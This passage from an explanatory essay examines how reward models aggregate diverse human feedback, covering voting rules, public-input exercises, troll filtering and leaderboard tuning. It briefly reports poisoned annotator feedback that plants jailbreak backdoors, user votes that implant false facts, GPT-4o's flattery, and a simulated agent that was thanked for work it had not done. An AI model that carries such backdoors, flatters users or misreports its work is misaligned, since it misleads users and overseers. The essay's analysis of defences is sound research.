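The reward model scores A higher, although A does more harm than good. If the 40 had each lost only a tenth of a point, the labels and scores would have been the same.

Reinforcement learning then widens the gap, as in the café example. If λ = 0.1 and training reaches its mathematical limit, a model that began by giving the two answers equally often would end up giving A about 58 times for every B, even though 40 of every 100 people had voted against A.

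Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that no method can always rank answers by their average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Their example is a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its customers come from well-off families and vote against answers about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for college. Training on those votes makes the chatbot slightly more convenient for the majority but hides the information from the students who need it most.

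### An old voting rule inside the reward model

When there are more than two answers, a fitted reward model behaves like a voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in the eighteenth century. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers:

BC(a) = average of P(a preferred to b) over all other answers b

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Bradley-Terry method ranks answers exactly by this count if people compare all pairs equally often and the reward model can give each answer any score. The method adjusts each answer's score until its predicted win rate, averaged over all opponents, equals its actual win rate. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the answer that wins more often on average gets the higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace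 the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who worked on it long before language models existed. A real reward model has to generalise from far fewer comparisons, so its ranking matches the count only roughly.

The Borda count takes some account of how strongly people object. Suppose 60 people rank A first and B second among ten answers, while 40 rank B first and A last. On average, A beats the other answers 60% of the time and B beats them 93% of the time, so B wins. Halpern and colleagues say the rule favours broad acceptability, and repeat the classic complaint that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

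In this example, the eight other answers rescued the minority, so the result depends on what else the developer happened to show people. That makes the rule fragile, because language models often write several versions of the same answer. Suppose again that 60% of people prefer A to B. The developer now adds B2, a slightly clumsier copy of B that everyone ranks just below it:

| Answer (invented numbers) | Beats A | Beats B | Beats B2 | Borda count |
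|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| B2 | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now comes first because it gained easy wins against its own copy, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. If A is a careful refusal and B complies with a dangerous request, the reward model could score compliance higher merely because the language model wrote more versions of it. Exact duplicates are easy to remove, but paraphrases are harder to detect.

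Many developers partly avoid the problem by reducing several people's labels to a majority vote before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. A beats both B and B2 by 60 to 40, so A comes first again. However, a 51–49 split now counts the same as a unanimous vote, and the data no longer include the 40 people whom A served badly.

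### Proposals from voting theory

The study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision is called social choice theory. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers already use a voting rule without having chosen it, and that they should choose one openly. They show how much depends on the choice with 23 voters and three answers:

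| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three respectable voting rules each pick a different answer from the same ballots. C wins under the Borda count. A wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the answer with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those votes. B wins under ranked pairs, which compares the answers two at a time and, if the results form a cycle, drops the narrowest victory.

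One of their proposals fits easily into an ordinary training round. The developer asks a jury, rather than one annotator, to rank the responses to a prompt, combines the rankings by a published rule and trains the reward model on the result. This costs more, since a jury of seven has to produce seven times as many rankings.

A cheaper proposal is to train a model that predicts how a person with given characteristics would rate a response. The developer could then simulate a representative population, combine the predicted ratings by a stated rule and use the result as the reward. It could also hold a simulated vote each time someone asks a question, or show several winning answers side by side.

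The weak point of a simulated jury is the accuracy of the simulation. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers told a small language model to rate the safety of images from the viewpoint of a particular group, such as Asian women of a certain generation. This moved its ratings only slightly and inconsistently closer to those of real group members. A larger model might do better, but Ali and colleagues found disagreement within groups, which limits how much anyone can predict from a demographic label. A simulated jury could therefore look representative while repeating one model's stereotypes.

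Developers could also ask people how much an answer helps or harms them, which would reveal the loss of 5 points that comparisons hide. But this gives people a reason to exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two people rate a response 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. The average is 5 if she reports her true rating, but it falls to 4, closer to what she wants, if she reports 0. The median, or middle rating, stays at 6 whatever she reports, so she gains nothing by lying.

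But the median also hides honest reports of serious harm. In the example of the 60 and the 40, the median effect of A is +1 and the average is −1.4. A developer that adopts the median to resist manipulation will approve A, the same result as with the Bradley-Terry model. The average reflects the harm, but it gives some protection against manipulation only if few people lie. If all 100 people had gained 1 point, it would take 17 of them falsely reporting a loss of 5 to push the average below zero. Averages therefore suit panels whose members the developer has recruited and checked, while medians are safer for open voting on the internet.

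### Two attempts to ask the public

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) tried to draw a chatbot's rules from a wider group of people. Working with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, the company invited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in traits such as age and income. They voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a "public constitution". About half of its ideas matched those in the company's existing constitution, but it put more weight on impartiality and accessibility.

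Anthropic then trained two small models, one on each constitution. They performed about equally well on language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public version showed less social bias on a standard test. The practical effect was modest. Anthropic later drew on this work to add a principle about respect for people with disabilities to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

The public supplied the ideas, but Anthropic made almost all the other decisions. Its staff chose who could take part, removed or merged statements, set the level of support a statement needed and decided whether to use the results in a product. Requiring broad support is a reasonable way to find common ground, but it also excluded the most divisive statements, which leaves the developer to settle the questions on which people disagree.

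For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked alternative answers to sensitive questions and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It found broad agreement, changed the Spec on some points of disagreement, and postponed or rejected other suggestions.

OpenAI published the data, so outsiders can check how it read the results. But the company wrote the questions, interpreted the answers and decided which objections to accept. A change to the Spec affects users only once OpenAI trains its models to follow the new text. Like OpenAI's expert council, participants in both exercises could only advise, and they had no vote on whether a model was fit for release. A sample of 1,000 people in 19 countries is also too small to represent the minorities within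 each country.

### Trolls and false votes

Public feedback also attracts people who want the model to misbehave. In August 2022, Meta opened BlenderBot 3, an experimental chatbot, to adults in the United States and asked them to rate its messages. Some users tried to draw out offensive remarks and could then reward them with good ratings. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial and non-adversarial case*, tested ways of separating helpful users from trolls. Methods that considered a user's whole record generally did better than those that judged each message alone. Fifty odd ratings in the same direction are much less likely to be a mistake than one. Meta later used feedback from the public trial to train an improved version of the chatbot.

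Annotators who submit plausible labels with a hidden purpose are a more serious worry than trolls who shout obscenities, who are relatively easy to find. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, found that dishonest annotators could leave a model with a hidden weakness that ordinary tests would probably miss. However, the attack became much harder to sustain through the full training process, and making it reliable required control of an unrealistically large share of the labels. A company that spreads its labelling over many workers is therefore better protected than one that relies on a few.

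Ordinary users may also have some power to plant false beliefs in a model. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues showed that people who could only talk to a model and vote on its answers could make it more likely to repeat invented facts to others. This undermines the assumption that a thumbs-up can affect only a model's tone. The experiments used a research model without the checks of a commercial product, so they establish that the risk exists but not how large it is for ChatGPT or Claude.

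Most strategic feedback may be far less dramatic than trolling or an attack. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who vote under the Borda count can gain by misreporting their preferences, and Conitzer and colleagues cite a classic result that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards tactical voting. An annotator who believes that a model refuses too much might mark every refusal as terrible, even those she thinks are only a little stiff. A developer would find it very hard to tell her from someone with strong opinions.

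### Tuning to a public ranking

Developers can also distort a ranking even when the votes are honest. On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called LMArena, people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The votes produce a ranking that developers quote when they release a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that the site let some large companies test many private versions and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The paper also reported that a few companies received a large share of the voting data, and that training on such data could considerably improve a model's results on similar questions.

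Part of the advantage is luck, as when a developer picks the highest-scoring of ten equally good candidates on a fixed set of prompts. Another part comes from adapting models to what the site's visitors like. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that ranked second had been tuned for conversation. Meta released a different version to the public, which ranked far lower when the site tested it.

LMArena disputed several of the paper's figures and its simulation of how much a company could gain. It said that its policy on private tests was public, that any developer could submit models, and that helping developers find the version people prefer was a legitimate use of the site. It also tightened its rules and acknowledged that Meta should have made clearer which model it had submitted. The reply is partly persuasive, because choosing the version that people like best isn't cheating. But readers can't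 judge a published score properly without knowing how many versions the company tried.

For safety, who votes and on what matters more. Kirk and colleagues used the same method to rank models on data from Chatbot Arena and from their own participants. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse among the participants, and some open models did better. The participants talked more about values and controversy, while the Arena's visitors asked more about programming and other tasks. Refusals also significantly lowered the participants' ratings, so a developer that tunes a model to win such votes has a reason to make it refuse less, whether or not the refusals were justified.

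### What the defences remove

The simplest defence is to limit each user's influence. If 1,000 honest users cast 5 votes each and one troll casts 2,000, the troll supplies 29% of the votes. A limit of 5 votes per user reduces that to 0.1%. The troll can get around the limit by opening 400 accounts, so it works only where creating an account is difficult. A limit seldom suppresses minority views, but if a handful of speakers of a small language report most of the model's faults in that language, a strict limit will discard many of the only reports the developer has about them.

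Anomaly detection flags unusual patterns, such as hundreds of similar votes within an hour. Real users also produce sudden bursts of similar feedback when something goes wrong. In April 2025, complaints about GPT-4o's flattery arrived over a single weekend, and a filter that discarded every burst might have removed them. Staff should therefore read a sample of a burst before deleting it.

Developers can also give less weight to raters who often disagree with others, but this is the filter against trolls most likely to remove honest minority views. Suppose raters normally agree with the majority label 85% of the time. A minority of raters recognises coded insults that most raters miss, and these appear in 30% of the conversations. A careful troll answers honestly except on the 20% of conversations that matter to him. The minority would probably disagree with the majority label more often than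 the troll does, so their ratings would be given less weight than his.

| Rater (invented numbers) | Agreement on most conversations | Agreement on the disputed ones | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical member of the majority | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Member of the minority | 85% | 15% | 64% |
| Careful troll | 85% | 15% | 71% |

A developer that excludes everyone below 70% will remove the whole minority and keep the troll. The minority in this example is realistic, since annotators from the group under attack were more likely to see hate speech in Weidinger and colleagues' red-teaming study. Using experts as the standard does not solve the problem, because the crowd's majority in the DICES data disagreed with the experts on a third of the conversations. A filter based on expert labels would therefore have penalised the most typical raters.

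The DICES data also show how hard it is to know what a filter has removed. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* describes a screening process that flagged raters who disagreed with others unusually often, repeatedly gave the same answer, or worked unusually fast or slowly. People then checked the flagged raters by hand. In the set of 350 conversations, the published counts before and after screening imply that the researchers removed 14 of 61 men but only 5 of 62 women, and 6 of 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latino raters. The counts don't show whether the men were more careless or held views that looked like carelessness. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that telling sincere disagreement from error needs more work.

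A developer can also use checks that depend less on opinion, such as showing a rater the same conversation a week later to see whether the answer changes, including a few questions with undisputed answers, and comparing raters with others from the same background. Honest raters in a minority would pass all of these checks. Careful trolls might too, but raters who click at random, who are probably much more common, would not.

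### Keeping the disagreement

A developer can keep raters' disagreements in the training data instead of deciding who is right. Ali and colleagues combined the same toxicity ratings in five ways and trained models on each version.

| How they combined the ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
| Took the majority vote | −0.158 |
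| Used the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

The poor result for unanimous ratings may largely reflect a lack of data. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses, so requiring unanimity would have left only around 260 of the 1,761. Averaging is a more informative comparison because it leaves one rating for each response, yet it did almost as well as keeping all the ratings. An average of three ratings still partly reflects a lone objection, whereas a majority vote discards it. Extra labels had brought little benefit in Meta's experiment with chat characters, but the annotators there were choosing the more engaging of two responses and could not record how strongly they objected to one.

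A reward model can also represent disagreement directly. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each response a range of possible scores instead of one number. They used Anthropic's data, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but left out which criterion each judgment was based on. They then checked how often each reward model preferred a response that complied with a jailbreak prompt over a safe one.

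| Reward model | Preferred the jailbroken response | Agreed with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring each response near the bottom of its range, which penalised answers that looked good by one standard and terrible by the other. Recording the disagreement did not help by itself, since the model that used the average of its range did worse than the standard one. The researchers tested only the reward models, so the results don't show how a chatbot trained with them would behave. The disagreement also came from two sets of instructions, which divide more cleanly than people's opinions do.

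Cautious scoring might not protect the 40 people in the earlier example, because these reward models also learn from comparisons, and the 40 would vote the same way whether they lost 5 points or a tenth of a point. If people instead rated how much each answer helped or harmed them, the loss of 5 points would set the low end of A's range. But cautious scoring also gives manipulators more power. If 2% of raters agreed to call a good answer dangerous, the answer's average score would barely change, but the low end of its range could fall a lot. A developer that wants to listen to small groups therefore needs to be more certain that their members are real.

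It is safest to check who people are before they rate anything, rather than judge them afterwards by their opinions. Aroyo and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues and the two public exercises all recruited their participants, which makes fake accounts harder to use and lets researchers see which groups are missing. Developers can't easily do the same with millions of users, and many people would refuse to tell a chatbot company their ethnicity or politics. It therefore makes sense to use open feedback to find problems and a recruited panel to decide what the model should do about them. Even a verified panel can only judge what its members can see. In Kongsilp's simulation, honest customers thanked an agent for work it had not done.
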